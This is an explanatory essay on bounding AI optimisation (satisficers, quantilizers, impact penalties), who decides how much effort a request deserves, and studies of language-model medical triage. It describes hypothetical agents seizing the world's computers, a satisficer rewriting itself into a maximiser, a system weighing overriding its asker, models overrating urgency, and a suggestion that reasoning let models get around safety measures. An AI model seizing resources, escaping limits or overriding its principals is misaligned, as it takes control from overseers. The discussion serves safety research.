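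*Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a satisficer may reach its threshold most easily by turning itself into a maximiser. A commenter illustrated this with Sally, a satisficer on a game show whose target is an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and so expects 9 before the toss, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser. The example is contrived, and other commenters objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no need to change. But it also has no reason not to, and it could also build a separate maximiser to do the work.

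Capping the score doesn't solve the problem. The earlier agent that scored 1 for a proof and 0 otherwise already had a capped score and still took all the world's computers.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) gives the agent a target range with an upper and a lower limit. If the target were a probability of success between 0.90 and 0.97, the agent could not use all the world's computers, because that plan would be too likely to succeed. It could still seize half of them if that gave a probability of 0.96. To rule out that plan, the builders would need a second target, such as a range for the amount of computing power used.

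### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed another design, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. It starts from a probability distribution over ordinary plans, which might reflect how likely a person would be to carry out each one. It then ranks the plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction q. If q is 0.01, it picks from the top 1 per cent.

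Let p(a) be the ordinary probability of plan a. Plans outside the top fraction now have no chance of selection. Those inside it keep their relative probabilities, but these have to be scaled up to add to one, so

new probability of plan a ≤ p(a)/q

Now let h(a) be the harm that plan a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding over all plans gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of an ordinary plan

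The bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds the builders never thought of, and nobody has to define harm for the system. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduced the work, quantilizing is also the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

Suppose that one in a billion ordinary plans in the Riemann story involves taking the solar system apart. A maximiser always picks such a plan if it ranks highest. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks one with probability at most 100 × 0.000000001, or one in ten million. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The choice is very likely safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten.

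The design also addresses the satisficer's tendency to create maximisers. If people who are asked for a proof would rarely build an unrestrained maximiser to find it, the quantilizer will rarely do so either.

But one in ten million is a large risk to take for a proof. With eight billion people on Earth, it means an average of 800 deaths per request. Sampling from the ordinary distribution in this invented example would already cause an average of eight, and the quantilizer can multiply that by a hundred. Real people cannot take the solar system apart, so the true base rate may be far lower, but the builders would need to estimate it for plans that a superintelligence could carry out. MIRI also noted that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

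Repeated choices weaken the bound as well. A million independent requests, each with a risk of one in ten million, would carry a combined risk of nearly 10 per cent. If the system quantilizes each step of a plan separately, the probability of a particular sequence can grow by a factor of 100 at every step. Over five steps that is a factor of ten billion, more than enough to cancel a base rate of one in a billion. The builders can avoid this by having the system quantilize whole plans, but then it has to choose a complete plan in advance and cannot quantilize again as it learns more.

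### Charging for changes to the world

An impact penalty subtracts a charge from the score for changing the world. In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, the system maximises

U = u − μR

where u is the score for the task, R measures the system's impact, and μ sets how much impact counts. They wanted u to have an upper limit, so that success at the task could not make up for unlimited impact.

To measure R, the system compares the world it expects with the world that would exist if nobody had managed to turn it on. The two worlds will always differ in the positions of countless atoms, so the system compares only certain features. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested using millions or even billions of these, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that turning on the system makes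 to the probability of any combination of their values. A machine that dismantled the solar system would almost certainly change some of these features.

Suppose using the data centre gives a 0.90 probability of finding a proof and has R = 0.001, while using the world's computers gives a probability of 0.99 and has R = 0.8. If u is 1 for a proof and 0 otherwise, doing nothing scores zero. The system then prefers the data centre to both alternatives for any μ between about 0.11 and 900, so the builders have plenty of room for error in choosing μ.

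Builders have much less room in choosing μ if the proof itself changes the world. A machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be widely reported, and Armstrong and Levinstein warned that even the news that an AI had done something might affect economic policy or philosophy. Suppose this raises R to 0.95 for using the data centre and 0.99 for using the world's computers. If μ is above 1, the system does nothing. If μ is below 1, it seizes the world's computers. It never chooses the data centre, because most of the penalty comes from the proof and seizing the computers adds little. If builders gradually lowered μ until the system did something, its first action would be to seize the world's computers.

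Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to leave the system's message out of the calculation of R. The proof and the news about it would then no longer increase R, but seizing computers still would. R would not guard against harm from the message itself, which is a serious problem for advice about the stock market but less of one for a formal proof, because a computer can check it.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) penalised an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing at that step. Gains count as well as losses, so the penalty would apply to an agent that seized computers and became better at nearly everything. In one of their small grid-world tests, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. Using five randomly generated goals in the penalty was enough to discourage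 this side effect, although nobody had told the agent what counted as a side effect.

The weight of the penalty mattered here too. Side effects began to appear when it was small, and when it was above 1 the agent never reached the goal, because the reward for getting there was 1 minus the weight. It seemed to Turner and colleagues that designers could start with a high weight and lower it until the agent became useful. This worked in a grid world, where they could try many settings and see every side effect, but if they set the weight too low for a superintelligence even once, they might not get a chance to correct it.

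*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that impact measures have been limited to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, partly because they require the state of the environment to be observable. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that any action changes an enormous number of things at the atomic level, so a meaningful measure has to depend on which changes people care about.

A simpler penalty has had some success with language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that can do each other favours, some of which harm an absent team. Penalising harmful favours reduced the rate of harm among what the paper calls "trap favours" from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also reduced the share of favours that the agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, so the penalty made them safer partly by making them less helpful. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI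 Safety and Security* (2025) says that most methods of limiting optimisation have not been tested in frontier AI systems. One exception is a training method in which the agent looks only a short way ahead and overseers rate its steps.

### Who sets the limit

The main objection to all these designs is that a limit suited to idle questions is too strict for a critical problem. A quantilizer, for example, can multiply the probability of any outcome, good or bad, by at most 1/q. Suppose that one ordinary plan in a million would solve a problem and one in a billion would cause a catastrophe. With q = 0.01, the chance of a solution is at most one in 10,000. Raising it to 90 per cent requires lowering q to about one in 900,000, and the risk of catastrophe can then be as high as one in 1,100. Nobody should accept that risk to satisfy their curiosity about prime numbers, but it would be well worth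 taking to stop an asteroid from destroying the Earth.

An impact penalty has the same difficulty. Armstrong and Levinstein described an AI that could aim a laser to deflect an asteroid but would not, because saving the Earth has an enormous impact. Somebody therefore has to decide which problems are important enough to deserve a higher limit, which is the judgement the designers did not trust the machine to make.

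The objection is weaker when ordinary effort is enough. The earlier formula for the best effort gave only about $115 of computing even for a million-dollar problem. A limit of $1,000 per request would have allowed that and still ruled out using the solar system for computing. But some critical problems need far more computing, or a plan with large side effects, and a generous general limit is not enough for them.

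Defenders of limits can reply that people should make this judgement, and can do so openly and in advance. A public body could decide that asteroid defence deserves a higher limit than theorem proving. Others could challenge the decision before anyone acted on it, and a user could not get more effort just by claiming a question was urgent.

People could also permit one large effect without loosening the limit on everything else. In Armstrong and Levinstein's solution to the asteroid problem, one AI calculates the laser's horizontal aim and another the vertical. Each measures its impact as if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss, so each can give the right coordinate while keeping its measured impact low. Together they deflect the asteroid, but neither is permitted to have any other large effect. The scheme works only if neither AI can observe that the other is on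 and people know about the asteroid when they set it up.

An emergency that nobody foresaw is harder to provide for. Suppose a hospital technician idly asks an AI at eleven at night why the clock in an infusion pump loses a second a day. Within its ordinary limit, the system finds a fault that will stop every pump of that model in hundreds of hospitals at midnight. Working out a repair would take a thousand times more computing than the limit allows, and the list of approved emergencies covers epidemics and asteroids but not clock faults. Cross and colleagues mention the same problem with contracts, where it is often practically impossible to identify every circumstance that could arise.

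The public body could add a general exception for threats to life, but someone would still have to decide at eleven o'clock whether it applied. If the system decides, the limit depends on its judgement again. A person on call could decide instead, after the system reported the fault and asked for more computing. A false alarm would take a few minutes of that person's time, and a machine with bad judgement could not raise its own limit. But the person would have less than an hour to decide and would have to rely largely on the system's account of the danger. The system also would not have called anyone if it had taken the slow clock for a curiosity and stopped at the first plausible explanation.

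## The view that importance often cannot be judged from the problem

The hospital technician who asked about the slow clock did not know that the question was critical, and the system discovered this only after working on it. Even a superintelligence with excellent judgement and a sensible limit on its effort could get such cases wrong, because a problem does not always include the facts that make it important. Those facts may be about the future, the asker's kitchen, or other people who want the same computers and have reason to exaggerate their need.

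### Value that arrives decades later

The usual example is number theory, the branch of mathematics that includes the Riemann hypothesis. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy called the "real" mathematics of Fermat, Euler, Gauss, Abel and Riemann almost wholly useless. He considered knowledge useful if it was likely to add to people's material comfort, now or in the comparatively near future. He wrote that Riemann had wasted his life if that was the only test, though he thought such work was worth doing as art. He also wrote that nobody had found a use in war for number theory and that nobody seemed likely to for many years.

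Thirty-eight years later, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman (1978), in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, described a way to publish an encryption key without revealing the decryption key. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, which anyone can use to encrypt a message. With the small primes 3 and 11, for example, the recipient publishes their product, 33, and the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a secret power, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4.

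Anyone who can split 33 into its primes can work out the secret 7. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, no known method can factor their product in a practical time on ordinary computers. The arithmetic works because of a theorem that Fermat stated in a special case and Euler generalised, and both men were on Hardy's list. Banks and armies now depend on cryptography of this kind.

A year before Hardy's book, Abraham Flexner, the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, defended research without practical aims in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939). He recalled asking George Eastman, who made his fortune in photography, to name the most useful worker in science. Eastman chose Marconi, for the radio. Flexner answered that Marconi had supplied only the last technical detail. James Clerk Maxwell had done the theoretical calculations in 1865, Heinrich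 Hertz had detected the waves in 1887 and 1888, and neither had cared about uses. Flexner also described Paul Ehrlich as a student in Strasbourg, who neglected his dissections and covered his desk with coloured spots. When his professor asked what he was doing, Ehrlich said he was just trying things out. Hospitals later used his stains every day to examine blood.

Flexner picked examples that had succeeded. He admitted that much laboratory work never becomes useful and that the waste "looks prodigious", but he thought the waste in developing bacteriology was negligible compared with what the field had achieved. This is a claim about averages, and a system can act on an average without knowing which question will prove useful.

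Suppose one idle-looking theorem in a thousand will be worth $1 billion in forty years and the others will be worth nothing. The average value is $1 million, or about $307,000 today if the system discounts the future at 3 per cent a year. If work costs $10 a unit and brings success at the same rate as in the earlier example, the system should spend about 10.3 units, or $103 of computing, on each theorem. It will waste that money 999 times in 1,000 and still have judged well, because reliable judgement about importance means estimating the odds accurately, as it does for a doctor or an insurer.

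But the reply depends on that figure of one in a thousand, and a list of famous successes is a poor way to estimate it. Some evidence suggests that a better judge could do better. Hardy considered relativity and quantum mechanics almost as useless as number theory, at least for the time being. Flexner, who was not a physicist, had already written that the work of Rutherford, Bohr and others on the atom had released forces that might transform human life. Even Hardy allowed that "Time may change all this", and according to the notes to an annotated edition of his book, he was wrong only about how likely military uses were and how soon they would come. A superintelligence could plausibly estimate both better than he did, but nobody knows by how much.

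### Facts that only the asker has

The parent and the hobbyist send identical messages, so forecasting skill does not help an AI tell them apart. Without other information, even a superintelligence has to treat them alike.

However, messages usually come with some context. The phone may be at home rather than on a woodland path. The user may have asked last week about a toddler's sleep, and may have sent the photograph within seconds of taking it. If each of these three clues is five times as likely in an emergency as otherwise, and the clues are independent, together they raise the chance of an emergency from 1 per cent to about 56 per cent. A weak system might overlook all three, so intelligence helps, but only to the extent that the context contains relevant information. The system can also ask the user when the answer is worth the delay.

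Both remedies have drawbacks. To use the clues, the system needs access to the user's location and past conversations, which many people would rather not give it. Asking the user helps only if the user knows the answer, and the technician would have said honestly that the clock was not urgent.

### One person's urgency against another's

Suppose a system knows everything about what two people want but has only one hour of computing to give. Ana wants help with a theorem and Ben with a design for a bridge. Their utility functions, which are consistent with every choice that either of them makes, contain these numbers:

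| | Ana | Ana × 1,000 | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rough answer | 2 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Full answer | 5 | 5,000 | 40 |

Suppose Ana can have either a rough answer for certain or an even chance of a full one. She takes the chance, because half of the full answer's value of 5 is more than the rough answer's 2. If her numbers are multiplied by 1,000, she makes the same choice, because 2,500 is more than 2,000. The factor multiplies both sides of every comparison she makes, so we can't tell from her choices which column is right. But the column determines who gets the hour. Ben values a full answer at 40, so he comes first if Ana values one at 5, and she comes first if she values one at 5,000.

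The economist Lionel Robbins made this kind of objection influential in the 1930s, and many economists concluded that comparisons between people are meaningless. John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replied that everyone makes them. For example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert considers which friend would enjoy it most. They only need to judge who would gain more from the ticket, not who is happier overall. Deciding who should get an hour of computing likewise only requires judging who would gain more from it.

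Harsanyi supposed that people's utilities differ because of their genes, upbringing and experience, and that one set of psychological laws connects these causes to what people feel. Then

a person's utility = F(the person's circumstances, the person's psychological make-up)

where F is the same for everybody. To compare Ana with Ben, the system estimates F for someone with Ana's make-up who gets the hour, and again for someone with Ben's. Harsanyi conceded that people know very little about F and will make significant errors, especially about those from very different cultures. But he pointed out that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless.

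The argument depends mostly on the assumption that F exists and has a single unit. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, notes that Harsanyi defended the underlying idea of similarity between people on pragmatic grounds, as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis. Harsanyi also proposed ratios for converting everyone's utilities into the same unit. Critics answered that putting everyone on a uniform scale does not measure how strong anyone's preferences are, and Gandjour thinks that several newer models fail in the same way. A superintelligence could learn far more than any economist about how people's minds differ, which would reduce the errors that worried Harsanyi, but it would still have to assume something like his idea of similarity to settle the factor of 1,000.

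A very rough version of the assumption may be enough to tell a critical problem from an idle one. Suppose Ben's request is instead about his child, who has swallowed poison. Ana also has a child, and she would not accept even a one-in-a-million risk to that child's life in return for her theorem. So she values the theorem less than a millionth as much as her child's life. Her request could outrank Ben's only if she cared about her child more than a million times as much as he cares about his. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) proposed a model in which such comparisons are approximate and the ranking is incomplete. Such a ranking can place the child ahead of the theorem even if it leaves two mathematicians who want the same cluster unranked.

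Harsanyi himself thought that some comparisons between people might be impossible. He gave the example of people who claim to get great enjoyment from a very esoteric form of abstract art. An observer who sees nothing in it may be unable to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He was reassured that few decisions depend on such cases. A system that answers idle questions would face them more often, since the value of satisfied curiosity is hard to see from outside. But ranking two curious people wrongly would usually do little harm.

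### When it pays to claim urgency

A system that works harder on urgent requests gives people a reason to call their requests urgent, as some users of language models already do when they write that their job depends on the answer. Suppose a system does 11.5 units of work for anyone who claims an emergency and 2.3 for everyone else, at no charge. These were the best amounts in the earlier example for answers worth $1,000,000 and $100. A curious user with $100 at stake gains about $10 by claiming an emergency, because the chance of success rises from 90 per cent to almost 100. If everyone does this, the system can't use the claim to identify real emergencies. If these make up 1 per cent of requests, its best policy is then to do 6.9 units for everybody, so people with real emergencies get less work than they would if the others were honest.

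Economists call a statement of this kind cheap talk. Making it takes no effort and commits the speaker to nothing, and the listener cannot check it. A superintelligence might become very good at catching liars by their wording, but people could have another AI write the message.

Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. A hobbyist who wants to know a mushroom's species gains nothing by pretending that a child has eaten it, because the system will reply with advice about poison centres instead. But people have a reason to exaggerate when doing so could get them something everyone wants more of, such as computing time.

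Charging for priority restores some of the information. The extra 9.2 units of work cost $92. If the system charges that much, the curious user, who would gain $10, declines, while somebody with $1,000,000 at stake gains nearly $100,000 and pays. Any price between those two gains would separate them. But what people will pay depends on their wealth as well as on how much the answer matters. A rich hobbyist might not notice $92, and a parent with $40 in the bank could not pay it.

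Suppose a quota lets each user mark three requests a year as urgent. Someone who uses a mark on a passing curiosity may not have one left when a child falls ill, so people, rich or poor, have reason to save their marks for what matters most to them. The marks show how each person ranks their own requests, but not how one person's requests compare with another's. The quota in effect treats everyone's three most urgent requests as equally important, which is unfair to a nurse who has thirty emergencies a year, compared with a retired chess player who has none. People could also open extra accounts, and a parent who has used all three marks may have a fourth emergency. A sensible system would treat the marks as evidence of importance and make an exception for danger to life, though people could make false claims to qualify for any exception.

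### Ants giving orders to humans

So far, the person asking at least understands the problem, but Vincent Conitzer argued in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025) that this might not last. Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, set aside whether a superintelligence would want to follow instructions. He worried that it would have options humans could never have imagined, so human concepts would be a poor guide to choosing among them. No human can give an example of such an option, so he wrote the fictional memoirs of humans whom ants had somehow got to serve them.

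In the first memoir, the humans have adopted the ants' priorities exactly. They build bridges and rush to spear anteaters, with little thought for their own safety. These priorities do not include infectious disease, so when ants start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, the humans do not know whether this calls for a response, and they carry on with their tasks while colonies collapse.

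Giving the humans more freedom leads to other failures. In the second memoir, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants would have hated this, but they could not have forbidden it because they have no concept of a farm. In later memoirs, tighter rules prevent such schemes but also prevent the humans from curing a fungal infection. Humans who may only inform the ants cannot explain a fungus to them, and those limited to actions that ants would recognise can lead an infected ant away from the colony but cannot develop an antifungal.

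The sixth memoir is closest to the Riemann story. In it, the ant hill is sacred and the humans may do anything else to protect it, so they have filled Mars with laboratories and are spreading through the galaxy for the safety of ants on one planet. The ants do not know what a planet is. Conitzer suspected that they might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills, but the rule does not allow it.

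In the last memoir, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans do, much as Russell's machine tries to infer what people want. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubted that the Council's question had an answer, because ants that could understand such an option would no longer be the same creatures. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting mostly on its own view of what is good for ants.

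The argument depends on how much smarter than people the machine would be. Conitzer considered the possibility that superintelligent AI would be only somewhat smarter, so that people could still contribute usefully to its decisions with effort and help. He saw no reason to be confident of this, and noted that after a century people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics. He also allowed that some of the memoirs might describe outcomes people could settle for.

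Even if the gap is very wide, people, unlike the ants, know that there are things they do not understand and can give instructions about them. A person can ask a system to report any threat to human life, including kinds that nobody has thought of. Such an instruction from the ants would have covered the fungus, but it would not have helped the humans judge whether ants want to travel near the speed of light. Conitzer's argument therefore seems stronger for decisions about the distant future than for most requests, where people understand both the emergency and the idle question.

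### When the system and the asker disagree

A system could overcome all these difficulties and still rank problems in a way the asker rejects. Suppose a retired engineer pays for a month on a computing cluster and asks a system to spend it on the Riemann hypothesis. The system concludes, perhaps correctly, that the month would do far more good if spent on a malaria vaccine.

Harsanyi's "principle of acceptance", which Gandjour quotes, supports staying with the theorem, because it holds that a person's interests depend fundamentally on their own preferences and not on what somebody else thinks is good for them. The engineer may also know something the system does not. Flexner's stories are partly about people whose work looked pointless to everyone nearby, and he thought no administrator could direct such work. A system that moved effort to whatever it ranked highest would be a very powerful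 administrator. Its mistakes would also be worse than the engineer's, because people who rank their own problems badly err in different directions, while one system that serves millions of them could shift all their effort the same wrong way.

The first reason to shift away from the asker's preferences is that a problem can matter to other people. The engineer's preferences are a poor guide to what a vaccine is worth to a child with malaria. Even Harsanyi left out irrational and antisocial preferences when he described how an impartial observer should judge for a whole society. Gandjour also discusses Matthew Adler's alternative, in which the observer has sympathy for people and considers their preferences without having to treat them as decisive, roughly as a parent does when making a child eat spinach. Respecting the asker's ranking can also defeat what the asker wants. If the system had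 treated the clock as idle, as the technician did, every pump of that model would have stopped at midnight.

The technician's case is easier because the disagreement is about facts. Once the system reports the fault, the technician will rank the problem as the system does, so neither has to overrule the other. The engineer may hear about the vaccine and still prefer the theorem. The system should then work on the theorem, since the engineer paid for the month and the work harms nobody. If it quietly worked on the vaccine instead, nobody could trust it with a task again. The argument for switching to the more important problem is much stronger when people would die because of a delay and the person who asked cannot be reached, or when the computers belong to a hospital rather than to that person.

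Telling people works only if they can follow what the system says. The humans in Conitzer's example could not explain the fungus to the ants, so they had to either let the colonies die or act on a ranking the ants could not check. Conitzer thought people might be more comfortable with the second option if there are moral facts that a superintelligence could discover. But he also asked whether they would accept its conclusion if the right thing to do was to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

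## Do current systems recognise how much a request matters?

When a message contains the facts that make a problem important, researchers can test whether a system notices them. Medical triage, which sorts patients by how soon they need care, suits this well because doctors can settle the right answer in advance. A system can show neglect by rating an emergency too low, or over-commitment by rating a minor complaint too high. The ratings don't show how much work the system then puts into a case.

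### A health chatbot's ratings

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began the tests reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. Three doctors decided how soon each patient needed care, on a scale from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Half of the 60 descriptions had one right answer, and the rest had two neighbouring answers that the doctors considered reasonable.

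The team ran each description 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient repeated somebody else's opinion of the symptoms. This gave 960 answers. The test was multiple choice, so the system had to pick one of the four letters.

Among the cases with one right answer, the system did best in the middle of the scale. It was right 93.0 per cent of the time when the patient should see a doctor within weeks, and 76.9 per cent when the patient should see one within a day or two. It rated emergencies too low in 33 of 64 answers (51.6 per cent), advising patients to wait up to 48 hours with conditions that can kill sooner. It rated minor cases too high in 83 of 128 answers (64.8 per cent), but these errors were much milder. It told most of these patients to book an appointment and sent none of them to the emergency department.

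The 51.6 per cent failure rate comes from 64 answers about only two conditions, severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), so it does not apply to emergencies in general. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The system missed no emergencies in 128 further answers about stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reactions and tears in the aorta. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how the illness will develop. In one asthma answer, it noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised and called this an early sign of poor breathing, but then treated it as less serious than it was because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

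Other details in the message changed the ratings too. Where two answers were reasonable, the rating shifted in 13.3 per cent of answers when the message included a remark such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, compared with 3.3 per cent without one. Slightly more than half of all shifts were towards less urgent care. However, 30 of the 32 shifts that followed a remark stayed within the range the doctors accepted, and a friend who has seen the patient does provide some evidence. The remarks had no significant effect on cases with one right answer. Race and sex had no significant effect either, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference that matters.

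Test results had a larger effect. When minor cases came with normal findings, the share whose urgency the system rated too high fell from 95.3 to 34.4 per cent. For example, it no longer recommended a doctor's appointment for a sore throat with a negative swab. The share of emergencies rated too low rose from 46.9 to 56.2 per cent when findings were included, but this could be chance.

In one case, a 27-year-old man wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when he gave only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when he added normal blood tests, although those results have almost no bearing on the danger he was in. The failure is equally serious for him whatever caused it, but the fault may lie in whatever triggers the banner and not in the model's rating, because the triage letter was the same in all 32 answers.

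### What a single letter leaves out

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the multiple-choice format had produced some of these errors. They gave the same 60 descriptions, without the added remarks, to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also rewrote each description in words a patient might use, keeping all the facts, and varied the form of the answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each assigned a letter to every free-text answer, including their own.

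| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | All cases: acceptable rating | Emergencies: rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence score | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The share of emergencies that the models seemed to miss ranged from a sixth to a half, although the medical facts never changed. (ChatGPT Health itself had underrated one of these four emergency descriptions when they came without added remarks.) The 50 per cent figure makes the models look more neglectful than they were, because every low rating behind it was a C, meaning care within a day or two, and that letter poorly summarises their advice. They typically told the diabetic patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency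 department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them.

About 60 per cent of the free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the patient had to check or watch for, and 37 per cent asked the patient a question. These models were doing roughly what a good system should do in the mushroom case, which is to advise and ask in the same message. The original test required the system to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' own test also stopped after one reply, so it doesn't show what the models would have done with the patient's answer.

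The team withdrew its earlier suggestion that models generally do better in free text after a larger replication pointed slightly the other way. The suggestion appeared in an earlier version of the paper and was based on a smaller set of cases. In one of those, an asthma attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely, while two Claude models got it right every time in both formats.

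Some of the apparent errors are disagreements between doctors. The doctor who checked the answers did not think that an asthma patient who can speak in full sentences clearly belongs in the emergency department. That doctor's own choice fell within the official range in only six of 15 disputed answers. This was one doctor and a deliberately difficult sample, but the result makes the official answers a less certain standard than the percentages suggest.

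*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the effect of the format, based on three small models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. While the models read a case, the information about its urgency looked similar in both formats, but it weakened when they had to choose a letter. The study did not establish that this causes the errors, but the finding fits the idea that a model can represent a case's urgency and lose some of that information before answering.

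Other recent studies, most of them small, disagree about which error is more common. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 each gave 150 written answers to questions about breathing problems. They rated 4.7, 9.3 and 13.3 per cent of cases too low and between 5.3 and 7.3 per cent too high. Among the high-risk cases, the shares rated too low were 8, 16 and 22 per cent. *Large language models for late-life depression* found a similar pattern. ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese model Doubao rated 10 to 22 per cent of cases too low and 8 to 11 per cent too high.

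*The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* found that ChatGPT overrated the urgency of 15 per cent of cases and underrated it in 5 per cent. No model told a high-risk patient to stay at home without urgent evaluation. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* found that ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies, including one that the British health service's online symptom checker missed, but overrated the urgency of a kidney infection.

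Nearly all of these cases are tidy descriptions written for a test. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* instead used unedited conversations from an emergency department, and reports that the models could judge severity accurately from symptoms and context alone. The study excluded critically ill patients, so it provides little evidence about missed emergencies. The models also read finished conversations, in which someone else had chosen the questions.

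### Newer models on the same cases

If a sense of importance comes with intelligence, as Pinker and Davis expect, newer models should do better than older ones on the same cases. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models and settings, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2. It used 45 real cases from people who had described their symptoms in an online community, and ran each case ten times. The models had to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care at home.

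Accuracy did not improve overall with newer models. The best result, 74 per cent, came from o1-mini, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem step by step before it answers). Most errors came from rating minor cases as more serious than they were. The table lists five of the models in order of release and does not distinguish between recommendations for emergency care and for other care.

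| Model | Recommended care when the patient needed it | Recommended staying at home when that was enough |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 99% | 15% |
| o4-mini-high | 86% | 49% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 98% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 100% | 1% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended a doctor in every case, so it missed nobody who needed care but did not separate serious cases from minor ones. The reasoning model o4-mini-high identified about half of the minor cases, but it recommended staying at home to 14 per cent of the people who needed care. GPT-5 reduced that figure to 2 per cent, but it identified only about a quarter of the minor cases. GPT-5.2 again sent nearly everyone to a doctor. It made 217 errors in 450 answers, and 216 of them overrated the urgency.

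This pattern looks more like a change in caution than a steady growth or decline in judgement. A system may recognise that a rash is almost certainly harmless and still recommend a doctor, because a missed illness does more harm than a wasted appointment. A triage rating therefore reflects both how important the system thinks a case is and how it weighs that against the cost of care. Kopka and colleagues suggested that safety measures might have kept earlier models from telling people to stay at home, and that reasoning helped later ones get around these measures. They also found that the least urgent of o4-mini-high's ten answers to each minor case was correct 77 per cent of the time, so the model often reached the right rating but did not give it reliably. They warned against choosing the least urgent answer for real patients, since this could miss an emergency.

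The study can't show whether newer models have become better at spotting emergencies, because only two of the 45 cases were emergencies. Every model except GPT-5 recognised both in all ten runs. GPT-5 missed an emergency two or three times in 20, depending on the setting.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues found weak evidence that more thinking does not always improve triage. They told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition was and how soon the patient needed care. GPT-5.3 Instant, a model with no adjustable reasoning, then scored 90.0 per cent, the highest figure in their paper. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.7 per cent without extended thinking and 81.7 per cent with it, mainly because it overrated more cases when using extended thinking. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may disappear if the test is repeated. But getting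 better at mathematics or programming clearly does not automatically make a system better at triage, and a few sentences of instruction may change its ratings as much as a new model generation does.

### Signs of high stakes inside a model

Researchers can also look for information about importance in a model's internal activity, rather than asking the model for a rating. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that read this activity as the model processes a text, to pick out conversations that might lead to significant harm. Although trained on artificial examples, the probes worked well on varied real-world data. They did about as well as medium-sized language models given the same job, using roughly a millionth of the computation. The model's internal activity must therefore contain a good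 deal of information about how much is at stake.

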